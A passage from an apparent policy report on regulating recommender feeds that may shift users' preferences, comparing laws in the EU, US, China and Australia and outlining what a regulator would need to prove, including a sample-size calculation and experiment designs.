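| KIDS Act | Proposed September 2026 | Minors' exposure and time spent | Partly, by delaying first use |
| Digital Fairness Act | Proposed November 2026 | Time spent | Poorly, because it focuses on decisions |
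| New York and California laws | Passed in 2024; litigation over California's | Inferred preferences to minors' exposure | Only indirectly |
| China's provisions | In force since 2022 | Inferred preferences and exposure | Partly, through rules on variety |
| Australia's plan | Planned | Exposure; creators' reach if it sets a default | Possibly, through creators' rewards |

### What a regulator would have to prove

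Under the DSA, the Commission could argue that a platform failed to assess the foreseeable risks of drift to well-being or public debate, without necessarily having to prove that drift has harmed anyone. It made a similar argument about addictive design. Evidence on long-term drift is currently so weak that whoever bears the burden of proof would probably lose. A report for the Commission, summarised in MLex's *Under-13s shouldn’t be allowed unsupervised social media use, report for EU says* (2026), recommends requiring platforms to show that their services are safe for minors.

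To show that a feed had caused drift, a regulator would need an experiment like the one suggested earlier for a music service. Researchers would randomly assign people to different feeds for many months, then compare their opinions and what they chose from identical options. They would repeat the comparison after everyone had spent a period on the same feed.

The sample needn't be enormous. By a standard calculation, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations requires about

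15.7 / d² people in each group

For the 0.12 found on X, that is about 1,100 people. For a difference of 0.05, it is about 6,300, or 12,600 if half drop out. Any platform covered by the DSA's strictest rules could recruit that many, but getting one to run the experiment is harder. The Commission can accept binding commitments from a company under investigation, as it did in 2024 when TikTok withdrew a scheme that rewarded users for watching videos. Such commitments could include a long-term experiment.

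Evidence of drift wouldn't be evidence of harm, since a feed that taught people to love jazz would also change their preferences. The regulator would have to show that the change damaged something the law protects, such as mental health, or that users objected to it. It would help to ask users before the experiment which preferences they want to have. For political opinions, a regulator would do better to ask whether the feed misled people or hid its influence than to judge the opinions they ended up with.

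An experiment of this size would barely affect creators, so measuring their response requires a different test. If Australia adopts a chronological default, it could introduce the change in one language community at a time, in random order. Researchers could then compare what creators in each community post and how many stop posting.

Under New York's and California's laws, teenagers can get a personalised feed without a parent's consent once they turn 18. As another test, researchers could check whether teenagers' tastes begin to change faster after that birthday. Many people also leave home at that age, so the comparison would have to include 18-year-olds in states without such a law.
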